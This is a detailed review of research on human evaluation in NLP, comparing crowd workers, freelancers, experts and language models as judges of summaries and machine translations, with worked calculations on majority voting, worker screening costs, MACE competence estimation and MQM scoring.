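p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.62 this is 0.24 + 0.44, or 68%. Larger groups do better, but slowly:

| Workers voting on each clause | Majority is right |
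|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 9 | 77% |
| 15 | 83% |
| 27 | 90% |

About 27 crowd workers together are as accurate as one freelancer. Three freelancers voting would be right 97% of the time, and matching that would take about 60 crowd workers.

The workers' errors were probably not independent, though, because people who check the same clause against the same story tend to make the same mistakes. The reported kappa allows a rough check. If workers with 62% accuracy made independent errors and answered yes about as often as no, two of them would agree on 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of the clauses, which gives a kappa of only 0.06. The reported kappa of 0.15 suggests that their mistakes overlapped, although Krishna and colleagues don't report how many clauses the workers judged, and chance may explain part of the difference.

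Adding votes helps less if workers tend to make the same mistakes, even on a modest share of clauses. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the clauses but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a quick reading suggests the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy is still 62%, and kappa would be 0.16, almost exactly the reported value. But on that last fifth, each extra vote makes a wrong majority more likely, so the majority's accuracy can never rise above 80% overall.

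A milder explanation fits the two figures equally well. Perhaps everyone judges the easiest 15% of clauses correctly and is right 55% of the time on the rest, which is little better than chance. A majority vote could then reach 90% accuracy, but only with about 125 workers.

### Errors that everyone misses

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, found mistakes that several judges shared, both among crowd workers and among freelancers. They had language models write 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit, then asked four crowd workers on Mechanical Turk and four freelancers on Upwork whether each summary was consistent with its story. A summary passed if at least three of the four judges in a group accepted it. The crowd workers passed 97% of the summaries and the freelancers passed 64%.

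The researchers then tried three more careful methods and merged the errors into one list, which showed errors in 60 of the 96 summaries.

| Raters | Faulty summaries found, out of 60 | Fleiss' kappa | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Mechanical Turk workers, whole summaries | 3 at most | not stated | not stated |
| Three Upwork workers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0.85 | $300 |
| Three of the researchers, whole summaries | 43 | 0.27 before discussion | about 10 hours |
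| Three Upwork workers, with possible errors suggested by GPT-4 | 50, plus 15 false alarms | 0.23 | not stated |

(The paper's text states that the researchers themselves accepted 45% of the summaries. Its tables imply 55%, so 45% is probably the share they rejected.)

The majority vote of the Mechanical Turk workers was correct on at most 39 of the 96 summaries, which is worse than tossing a coin. Adding more workers of the same kind would only have reinforced the wrong answers.

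The sentence-by-sentence result is more troubling. A kappa of 0.85 would normally persuade a researcher that the labels were sound, yet the three freelancers missed 25 faulty summaries. In one story, a man turns the main character down and his husband then insults her, but the summary says the same man did both. Only the raters who had GPT-4's suggestions noticed this error. The count slightly overstates the freelancers' accuracy, because the researchers accepted as real every error the freelancers flagged.

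Hard-to-spot errors became more common as models improved. Subbiah and colleagues called an error easy if all three freelancers caught it and hard if only two did. Of the summaries in which the freelancers found errors, 6 of 15 from older models had only hard errors, compared with 15 of 20 from newer models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. A group of raters that was good enough for one generation of models may therefore miss many of the next generation's errors.

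### Earlier comparisons on news summaries

Gillick and Liu (2010) ran into the same problem much earlier, in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*. They used Mechanical Turk to repeat part of an official evaluation in which experts had scored 100-word summaries, each covering ten news articles. Two workers scored each of eight systems on 44 topics. The 704 scores cost $55, including Amazon's fee (then 10%). To save time, workers read two reference summaries instead of the articles.

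The researchers rejected nearly 30% of the HITs because workers finished them in under 25 seconds, usually by scoring everything 10. Raising the pay from $0.07 to $0.10 led to more rejected work, perhaps because it attracted workers mainly interested in the money.

The remaining workers gave the highest score for overall quality to a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. The experts had ranked it sixth of eight. Copied sentences in their original order read smoothly, and the workers seem to have rewarded this more than content. Gillick and Liu doubted that more workers per summary would bring the workers' ranking closer to the experts'. The experts were not fully reliable either, since the same expert gave two identical summaries the same score only 53% of the time.

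Expert judgment was slow as well. Gillick and Liu estimated 25 minutes to read the ten articles on a topic and five minutes to assess each summary. At that rate, comparing two systems on 30 topics would take one person 17.5 hours and cost $350 at $20 an hour.

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), both crowd workers and experts saw the source article. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts scored each summary that 16 models wrote for 100 news articles, giving 8,000 crowd judgments and 4,800 expert ones. The workers had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more, and they earned an average of $12 an hour. The experts had all written about summarization, one in an undergraduate thesis.

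At first the crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 against 0.41. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, and their alpha rose to 0.71. They could see one another's scores during this review, so the higher figure partly reflects experts moving towards their colleagues' scores. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

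The experts and the crowd workers differed, for example, on a summary that correctly reported that a Buckingham Palace guard had slipped on a manhole cover, but said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for factual consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently lowering every score because they noticed something wrong. Adding more crowd workers would have made the average steadier, but it would still have reflected their general impression of the summary.

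*Rating Roulette* (2025) recalculated agreement for each quality. The experts' alpha was 0.80 for consistency and 0.40 for relevance, while the crowd workers' alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 for every quality. Agreement between the two groups was at most 0.25.

*One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) cites both comparisons as its reason for using three master's students, instead of crowd workers, to provide 8,736 ratings of summaries of product reviews.

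### The price at which a crowd breaks even

The freelancers in *LONGEVAL* took a median of 41 seconds per clause when they worked without aids. At $15 to $16.50 an hour, each judgment cost $0.17 to $0.19. Hiring 27 crowd workers would cost the same if each were paid about half a cent per clause, after Amazon's 40% fee for large groups. At the freelancers' pace, that is around $0.40 an hour. If 125 workers are needed because their mistakes overlap, the payment drops to a tenth of a cent each.

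The freelancers actually cost somewhat more, since a median ignores the slowest judgments and the calculation leaves out screening and Upwork's fee. Even at double the price, 27 crowd workers would have had to work for less than a dollar an hour to match that. The crowd was therefore not cheaper at any reasonable wage, whereas with the short stories it was cheaper than the teachers until researchers discarded about a quarter of its ratings.

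This calculation assumes that the researcher needs to know which individual clauses are false. A researcher who only wants to rank two systems can average the ratings over many clauses, so each rater's accuracy matters less. A real difference of 10 points between the systems shrinks to 2.4 points in the ratings at 62% accuracy and to 8 points at 90%. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 11 times as many judgments, so the crowd's break-even wage is roughly $1.20 an hour.

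That is still far too low, and the estimate holds only if raters are equally likely to miss either system's errors. If the better system makes subtler errors, weak raters will miss more of them and overstate its lead.

### Asking smaller questions

Researchers can also make raters more reliable by changing the task. Krishna and colleagues compared ratings of whole summaries with scores based on yes/no answers about single clauses. On the story summaries, the standard deviation of different raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale, was 18.5 points for whole-summary ratings and 6.8 for clause-by-clause scores. On the biomedical summaries, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Where the researchers had stopped the models from copying long phrases from the article, it fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3.

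The method alone does not explain the difference between the two sets of ratings. Different people gave them, and the whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier study that used a scale of 1 to 100. Averaging many yes/no answers also hides disagreement, since two raters can reject different clauses and still get the same score. Agreement on single clauses is more convincing evidence for the method. All three raters agreed on 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the biomedical ones, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

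Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order. The clause-by-clause scores had less uncertainty, so a researcher would need fewer summaries to reach a firm conclusion.

Checking every clause is slow, so the researchers calculated how the summaries would have ranked if each rater had judged a random half of the clauses. This ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking based on all the clauses. Kendall's tau compares two orderings, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, so 89% to 94% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. These values are slightly inflated because the half is part of the full set it is compared with.

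Judging only half the clauses also widened the spread between raters by 30% to 40%. On the biomedical summaries, raters who judged 30% of the clauses or fewer disagreed more than those who scored whole summaries. Sampling suited the models of 2022 because they made many errors. But if a summary contains only one false clause, a rater who checks a random half of the clauses will miss it half the time, and three raters with independently chosen halves will all miss it one time in eight.

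Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not help much. Freelancers who saw automatically chosen highlights scored 92% and took 48 seconds per clause, compared with 93% and 41 seconds without them. The highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of each summary. Nearly all the freelancers who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole document anyway.

Reading the document takes the same time however many clauses a rater judges, so the average time per clause falls as the rater judges more clauses from the same summary. Without highlights, the first five clauses took a median of 116 seconds each. A crowd worker who does one short HIT and leaves either works at this slow pace throughout or skips the reading.

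### Summaries of whole books

Paying people to read a novel can cost more than paying them to judge a summary of it. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this expense by advertising on Upwork for people who had recently read a new book for pleasure. They hired 14 readers, who covered 26 books and checked 3,158 claims from summaries by five language models. The readers labelled each claim, explained the label and quoted evidence from the book where they could.

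Annotators spent about 11 hours on each book and earned $200, or roughly $18 an hour. The total was $5,200 for about 286 hours of work, or $40 per summary and $1.65 per claim. The books averaged 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 90,000 words. Paying someone at the same rate to read a book from scratch would have added six hours and over $100.

Second readers were hard to find, so Kim and colleagues could measure agreement on only two of the books. On 115 claims, the two readers gave the same label 91.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Individual readers were also consistent. In 46 cases, the first and last summaries of a book made essentially the same claim, and the reader always gave both versions the same label. This consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct, because a reader who has misremembered a plot will repeat the same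 mistake.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, argue that people working from memory can check a book only superficially. They divided 16 novels into passages of about 3,000 words, gave models the whole novel, asked them questions about each passage, and checked the answers against that passage alone. Three postgraduates, paid $30 an hour plus bonuses, agreed on the correct labels through discussion.

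Deng and colleagues compared these labels with the majority vote of three Mechanical Turk workers, all of whom had passed an English test modelled on the task. The crowd matched the experts on 86.8% of items when judging whether a summary mentioned a given fact, but on only 67.8% when judging whether the passage supported a sentence. The lower figure is almost exactly the 68% calculated above for three *LONGEVAL* workers, but this may be coincidence, since Deng and colleagues don't report how accurate each worker was. The first task requires reading a short summary and the second some 3,000 words of a novel, which suggests that the crowd struggled mainly with reading long texts.

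Researchers still used crowd workers for large jobs. *UniSumEval* (2024) had each of its 8,133 summary sentences checked by three screened Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid 50% more than the US minimum wage. At 41 seconds each, those 24,399 judgments would take about 280 hours, or about 93 hours for each of three freelancers.

By then, software had become a serious alternative to human judges for checking at this volume. In the study by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with the experts on 91.6% of the sentences when it was given the right passage. An existing method that gave GPT-4o the full novel reached only 52.9%.

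## Screening 200 Mechanical Turk workers to find 12 consistent raters

*LONGEVAL* got accurate answers by testing freelancers before hiring them. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach with Mechanical Turk workers, and is probably the most careful published attempt to make cheap crowd labour reliable. The researchers gave 200 workers two tests, kept the 12 who passed both, and compared them with untested workers on a real rating task.

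### The two tests

To take the first test, workers had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 99%. They read definitions of six qualities of a summary (whether it was understandable, compact, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article and focused on the main points), practised on examples and explained the instructions in their own words. They then read three documents, each with one summary, and answered yes or no for each quality. The last document came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

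Despite their 99% approval rates, 62 of the 200 workers failed the attention check. Another 112 passed it but disagreed with the researchers' answers more than once. The researchers invited the remaining 26, who disagreed at most once, to the second test. The pass mark was so strict that someone who matched the researchers on 90% of such answers would still fail at least a third of the time. Some of the answers, such as whether a summary is coherent, are also matters of opinion.

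The second test had ten HITs and took about an hour. In each HIT, workers read an article and scored four summaries from 1 to 10 for salience, meaning how well a summary captures the important information and leaves out the rest. The researchers didn't grade these scores, so anyone who finished all ten HITs passed. Of the 26 workers, seven never started, seven stopped partway, and 12 finished.

This test therefore selected for persistence more than skill. One of the 12 submitted most of the HITs in less time than an average person needs to read the article. Without that worker, Krippendorff's alpha for the group rises from 0.396 to 0.454.

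The researchers tested workers in four rounds of 50, in which one, four, three and four workers passed. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a team that ran a single round could have ended up with only one rater.

### Agreement on the real task

The main task had 30 HITs. In each one, workers compared four machine-written summaries with a reference summary and gave each of the four two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether the reference contained everything in the machine-written summary and one for the reverse. All 12 workers who passed the screening accepted the task, and eight finished it within a week.

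For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the same HITs to 276 workers who had met the entry requirements but taken neither test. They also recruited eight workers through CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers find reliable people on Mechanical Turk. In this table, the cost per worker is the price of one full set of answers to the 30 HITs.

| Workers | Answers kept per HIT | Alpha | Stated cost per worker |
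|---|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 20 | 0.080 | not stated |
| Unscreened, then filtered by estimated competence | 2.4 | 0.380 | $175 |
| CloudResearch | 8 | 0.513 | $31 |
| Screened with the two tests | 8 | 0.534 | $27 |

The first and last groups differed in more than screening. The eight screened workers each completed all 30 HITs after an hour of practice on summaries, while the unscreened workers completed about two each and had little time to settle on a scale. Screened workers also appear to have earned more, $0.75 per HIT rather than $0.50, based on the costs. The gap in alpha is too large to dismiss, but practice and pay probably explain some of it.

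Two simple adjustments to the unscreened answers did little to improve agreement between raters. The researchers first kept only the 25 workers who had taken long enough to read the text and had finished at least three HITs, but alpha barely changed. They then divided the 20 answers to each HIT into four groups of five and treated each group's median as one rater's answer, which raised alpha to 0.188.

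### Estimating competence without an answer key

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) was the filter that raised alpha to 0.380. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues assumed in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (2013) that every question has one correct answer. They also assumed that a worker either gives that answer, with a probability called the worker's competence, or ignores the question and answers from habit, for example by always choosing the first option.

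The program starts with random estimates of the workers' competence. It uses these to calculate which answers are probably correct, uses those answers to revise the estimates, and repeats both steps 50 times. It does this from 100 different starting points and keeps the result that best explains the workers' answers.

The effect is that one trusted worker can outweigh several others. Suppose a worker with a competence of 0.9 answers yes and two workers with a competence of 0.2 answer no. All three pick yes or no at random when they aren't trying, and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. The first worker says yes with probability 0.95 if the answer is yes (0.9 plus half of 0.1) and 0.05 if it is no. Each of the others says no with probability 0.4 if the answer is yes and 0.6 if it is no. So

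P(yes) = (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.152 / 0.170 = 89%

although the majority voted no.

Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of crowd answers that already had expert answers. The better of its two versions gave competence scores that correlated with workers' accuracy at 0.90 or above. Workers' average Cohen's kappa with other workers was much less reliable as a measure of accuracy, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.80.

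A weakness of MACE is its assumption that anyone who tries will be right. If most workers read a story carefully and make the same mistake, MACE treats the mistake as the correct answer and lowers its competence estimates for the few who noticed it.

Hovy and colleagues designed MACE to give workers different weights rather than remove them. They warned that removing the worker who agrees least with the others always raises agreement, however good that worker's ratings are, and that there is no set point at which to stop.

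When Zhang and colleagues kept only workers with a competence of at least 0.5, they lost 81% of the workers and 88% of the answers. At a threshold of 0.7, alpha reached 0.754, the highest for any group on this task. But 12 of the 30 HITs then had no answers, and the average was 1.2 workers per HIT, so most workers' answers could not be compared with anyone else's.

### What a screened worker costs

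The two tests cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers found. The first test cost $280, including a 40% fee to Amazon because 50 people answered the same questions. The second test accounts for the other $234, assuming all 26 invited workers completed it. If the researchers paid only for finished HITs, the real total was about $419, or $35 per worker.

The table's $27 per worker covers the 30 HITs, at $0.75 each plus a 20% fee, but excludes screening. Dividing the $514 screening cost among the eight workers who finished the real task adds $64 each, bringing the total to $91 per worker. Each worker judged 120 summaries, so a usable judgment cost $0.76 with screening included, compared with $0.26 for CloudResearch and $1.46 for the answers kept after MACE filtering.

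Screening before the task was therefore cheaper than filtering afterwards, even for a single job. It was cheaper than CloudResearch only if the researchers could use the same workers many times, although Zhang and colleagues claim it was cheaper. Screening saved $4 per worker on each job, so eight workers would have to complete about 16 jobs of this size to recover the $514.

### Agreeing on the wrong answers

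The researchers then compared the crowd's answers with those of experts on 50 questions sampled from the real task. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank the items in the same order and about 0 if the scores are unrelated.

| Source of scores | Correlation with experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Screened workers | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| Unscreened workers, filtered by MACE | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
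| CloudResearch workers | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the intervals are too wide to establish how the crowd's scores relate to the experts'. This is true of the published intervals, but the standard formula gives intervals that wide for about ten questions, not 50. With 50 independent questions, the interval for the screened workers would run from about −0.25 to 0.31, which would allow a weak relationship but rule out anything close to GPT-4's result. Several questions used the same reference summary, so they were not fully independent, and the true uncertainty probably lies between that of the published interval and this narrower one.

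On one question, the experts and the crowd workers gave very different scores. The reference summary stated that chief executives who avoid the press are rare, and the machine's summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." When asked whether the reference contained everything in the machine's summary, the experts gave a median score of 1, while the screened workers and the CloudResearch workers each gave a median of 5.

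This did not show in the agreement scores. The experts had an alpha of 0.52, almost the same as the screened workers' 0.534, and the scores of the screened and CloudResearch workers correlated significantly with each other.

One likely cause is that the tests didn't cover the skill the real task required. Workers qualified by judging six general qualities and finishing a long set of salience ratings, then had to compare the information in two texts in both directions. By contrast, *LONGEVAL*'s test, which contained planted errors, used the same kind of question as its real task. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the second test.

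GPT-4, a model from 2023, could score all 240 questions for an estimated $0.32. Comparing two short summaries is easy for a language model, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that require reading a whole book. For this task, though, screening a crowd was already hard to justify on cost or correctness.

### Agreement as a target

In the second test, the 12 screened workers also agreed with one another more on the salience ratings than three volunteer researchers did, with an alpha of 0.396 against 0.201. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that their method finds high-quality workers.

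A simpler explanation is that the authors had selected workers who thought alike. All 12 had given nearly the same answers as the authors on the first test, while the three volunteer researchers had not been selected for agreement. With only three researchers and 40 summaries, the comparison is too small to show that experts in general agree less. Salience is also partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers' low alpha doesn't mean they were poor raters.

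Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, measured what happens when researchers filter such answers by agreement. They used two opinion datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers, people who answered without real effort. One contained 123 people's ratings of harmful language, and the other was the 2023 survey of Mechanical Turk workers' views on pay and screening. The team ranked everyone by MACE, by average Cohen's kappa and by CrowdTruth, and removed people, starting with the lowest ranked.

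All three methods often removed honest people with unusual opinions. On the ratings of harmful language, MACE and kappa identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of raters. On the survey, no cut-off did better than removing nobody. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. Someone who always gives the most popular answer agrees with others quite often, so a filter based on agreement can keep that person and remove an honest rater who disagrees with the majority. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters by these methods, because removing more moved the average answers away from those of the honest raters.

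A stricter filter can make sense when a question has a right answer, but it still needs some outside check. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked Mechanical Turk workers how long people who posted tweets would stay in the city they had tagged. For each batch, they repeatedly removed the worker with the lowest MACE score until alpha reached 0.6, a procedure Hovy and colleagues had warned against. They discarded about 30% of the answers and reported an average alpha of 0.68.

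The remaining workers' labels matched those of a group of language models on only 36% of the tweets, below the 46% expected by chance given how often each group used each label. For almost a third of the tweets, the workers expected the author to leave within a day and the models expected a stay of more than a month. At least one group was badly wrong, but neither this comparison nor the workers' alpha shows which.

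### Who pays for the screening

Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for the first test, or about $2 an hour by their own figures. The second test paid $7.50 an hour, barely above the US federal minimum wage. Of the 200 workers, 174 spent roughly half an hour each on the first test and did no further work. The researchers approved everyone's submissions, so nobody's approval rate suffered.

The paper nevertheless states that its pay met fair-wage standards, and links to a living-wage calculator. Its evaluation datasheet gives the same link in answer to whether a research ethics committee had approved the study, so it is unclear whether one had.

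The screening was inexpensive because it paid very little to the workers who failed. At a fair wage of $12 an hour for both tests, it would have cost about $2,050, or $171 for each of the 12 workers who passed.

Workers also had to do a lot of poorly paid work before they could take the test. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* uses the term "qualification labour" for tasks that people accept mainly to build the record that better-paying requesters demand. At its estimate of 140 seconds per task, the required 1,000 approved HITs take about 39 hours.

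Kummerfeld considers four remedies, each with a drawback:

- Screening questions at the start of a task are cheap, but anyone who fails them has worked for nothing.
- Checking quality afterwards, by collecting extra answers or dropping the weakest workers, moves the cost to the researcher.
- A short paid task open to nearly everyone, followed by invitations to those who do well, gets expensive if few people pass. It may also leave a group with unrepresentative opinions.
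- A lower threshold for approved HITs reduces the earlier work but doesn't end it.

He favours combining the last two, with attention checks during the main task. *Possible Stories* (2022), for which Mechanical Turk workers wrote story endings and questions about them, used the open paid test. Any worker could take the test, a shortened version of part of the real task, whatever their approval rate or experience, and the researchers set workers' pay to exceed $12 an hour.

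It is hard to tell how common such arrangements are. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. Only 18.7% of the descriptions mentioned whether the annotators were trained. Papers that used people to evaluate models also disclosed less about pay and quality control than papers that used people to build datasets.

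### Screening in 2025 and 2026

A later study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing raters for correctness. It recruited summary raters on Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform used mainly for research. Candidates scored the same 20 sets of summaries as an expert with a doctorate in the relevant field, using the same form as in the main study. They passed if their scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or higher on all four qualities. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed.

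This test measured the skill the job required, which Zhang and colleagues' tests did not. But each collection of texts had only one expert, so a candidate could fail for having different taste from that expert. Liu and colleagues later excluded raters whose scores correlated at less than 0.60 with the others'. The final alpha of 0.70 to 0.84 therefore partly reflects two rounds of selection for agreement.

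The rejected candidates also did a lot of work. If all 620 finished the test, together they scored 12,400 sets of six summaries, more than twice the 5,460 scored in the main study.

Other projects have responded to disagreement by checking a person's work more closely rather than automatically removing them. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, candidates had to reach a 0.7 match with reference answers in an exam. When an answer differed, a supervisor read the candidate's written explanation to judge how serious the difference was. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) describes a tutorial and a quiz on three stories that experts had already judged. The researchers then checked agreement and working time after every batch, graded the work of unusual raters by hand, and had other people redo about 360 responses.

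Language models now help with these checks. *SimulatorArena* (2025) paid Mechanical Turk workers about $20 an hour to talk with AI systems, and admitted only those with Amazon's Masters label and an approval rate of at least 98%. After each batch, GPT-4o looked for poor submissions and the researchers reviewed the rest. They marked only about 6% of workers as low quality, though the strict entry rules, higher pay and different task could all have contributed to that low rate.

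*Auto-Features* (2026) had people match phrases in car adverts to lists of features and compared 44 annotator identities with a language model's labels. Its planned rule, which required poor agreement with both the model and other people, flagged nobody. The study still removed two identities for very low agreement with the model, after a check of every affected answer found clear misunderstandings. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. Replacing those 30 answers with the model's labels raised agreement between people and the model from 0.687 to 0.693, an almost inevitable increase, and left agreement among the people unchanged.

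## Machine translation judged by crowds and by professional translators

Crowd ratings can be misleading because of the raters or because of the rating method. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) separated these two causes for machine translation. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the same translations on the same scale, and other professionals marked every error in them. The translations came from the 2020 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers rank research teams' systems by human ratings each year.

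### Cheap ratings and claims of human parity

Early results favoured the crowd. In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative* (2009), Chris Callison-Burch reported paying Mechanical Turk workers about $10 in total to repeat judgments from the 2008 contest. Their combined answers agreed well with the experts', and better than BLEU scores did. In *Can Machine Translation Systems Be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (2017), Graham and colleagues kept only workers who were consistent with their own earlier scores, and ranked systems much as the original evaluation had. The systems in both studies made many obvious errors. To save money, the WMT organisers came to rely mostly on researchers and crowd workers.

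As the systems improved, such ratings began to suggest that machines translated as well as people. Microsoft researchers claimed this in 2018 for Chinese news translated into English. Toral and colleagues reassessed the claim that year and found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. Toral (2020) re-examined similar claims from the 2019 contest and rejected all of them except parity for English to German. He suspected that the raters' limited skill in translation had skewed the 2019 results, along with the lack of surrounding sentences and the use of a reference translation. His new evaluation changed all three at once, so it couldn't show how much the raters mattered.

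### Four sets of ratings

Freitag and colleagues used 1,418 segments of English news and 2,000 of Chinese news, where a segment is one or more sentences. Each segment had ten translations. The English segments had seven German translations by machines and three by people, one of which was a deliberately free paraphrase. The Chinese segments had eight English translations by machines and two by people.

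| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT evaluation, 0 to 100 | Researchers and translators, 0.47 ratings per segment | Crowd workers, 0.86 per segment |
| Crowd, 0 to 6 | 276 workers, 3 per segment | 70 workers, 1 per segment |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 6 translators, 3 per segment | 6 translators, 3 per segment |
| Other professionals, MQM | 6 translators, 3 per segment | 6 translators, 3 per segment |

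Raters scored each translation from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar, 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but had a few grammar mistakes, and 0 meant nonsense. They saw the source text beside each translation and could scroll through the whole document. The crowd workers had passed a proficiency test.

### How an MQM score is calculated

The MQM raters highlighted up to five errors per segment, gave each a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and graded its severity. A major error, which changed the meaning or broke the grammar, carried a penalty of 5 points. A minor error carried a penalty of 1 point, or 0.1 if it concerned punctuation. Raters could also note matters of taste, which carried no penalty. A translation too garbled to analyse received a penalty of 25 points.

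Suppose a German article reports that a company dismissed 300 workers on Monday. The English translation states that it hired them, misspells "Monday", contains one clumsy phrase and has a stray space before a comma. The score is

5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1

where 0 would be perfect. If a second rater notices only the major error and a third only the two ordinary minor ones, their scores are 5 and 2, and the segment's final score is the average, 4.7. A system's score is the average over all its segments.

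Choosing the weights involved some judgment. Freitag and colleagues tried several combinations on 10,000 random resamplings of the texts, looking for weights that gave a stable ranking. Even with the chosen weights, only 39% of the English-to-German resamplings and 28% of the Chinese-to-English ones reproduced the full ranking exactly. The chosen weights also gave a ranking that matched the other professionals' 0 to 6 ratings, so the two methods' agreement is not entirely independent evidence. But counting only major errors gave almost the same ranking, so the main results don't depend on the exact weights.

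### The rankings

For Chinese to English, the original crowd evaluation put a human translation last of nine. Professionals put both human translations first with either method. These are five of the ten translations, with ranks in brackets:

| Translation | Original WMT rank | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
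| Human B | 9 | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| THUNLP | 8 | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
| Online-B | 5 | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The professionals differed from the crowd mainly in leaving a clear gap between their scores for human and machine translations. The crowd's averages for all ten translations lay between 4.83 and 5.11, with no gap between human and machine. The professionals' scores for the eight machines were even closer together, between 3.89 and 4.03. Mechanical Turk workers had similarly hardly separated human stories from GPT-2's.

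For English to German, the crowd ranked two human translations first, but the lower of the two led the best machine by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.95 in the professionals' ratings. The crowd ranked the free paraphrase behind two machines, and the original WMT raters ranked it last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

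The types of error help explain why expertise mattered. In English-to-German translation, machines lost more than four times as many points as people for mistranslations, but only twice as many for awkward style. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning can easily satisfy a rater who only glances at the source.

### Crowd, professionals and automatic metrics

Freitag and colleagues report that the original WMT ratings correlated weakly with MQM for English to German and negatively for Chinese to English. The table compares all the groups by Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are. Its figures for automatic metrics are the paper's averages, and the others are calculated from the paper's published rankings.

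| Compared with MQM | English to German, all | English to German, machines only | Chinese to English, all | Chinese to English, machines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT ratings | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Crowd, 0 to 6 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Automatic metrics | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

(The original Chinese to English ranking uses scores adjusted for each rater's strictness. With the unadjusted scores, its correlation with MQM falls from 0.00 to −0.50.)

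Crowd workers did much better on English to German than the paper's general warning about them suggests. Their ranking of the seven translation systems was closer to the MQM ranking than the average automatic metric's was. On Chinese to English, their ranking was hardly better than a random order.

The paper reports that some metrics outperformed "human crowd workers", meaning the original WMT ratings. It highlights newer metrics, which use a language model's representation of the text instead of matching words. But even BLEU and similar older metrics had an average tau of 0.68 for English to German and 0.34 for Chinese to English, slightly above the WMT raters in one case and well above them in the other. Small differences in tau mean little, because there are only seven or eight translation systems and swapping a single pair changes tau by 0.07 to 0.10.

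Metrics were also poor at identifying good human translations. Their average correlation with MQM fell to 0.16 or less when the comparison included human translations. A team could therefore have used a metric to choose between two systems, but not to decide whether either system translated as well as people.

### Other differences between the groups

The original WMT ratings are weak evidence about crowds. The English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, and they rated different documents for different systems, so a system could score higher by getting easier documents. The Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers, but they compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese text. That reference was evidently Human A, since it has no score of its own, and Human B may have lost points for being worded differently from it.

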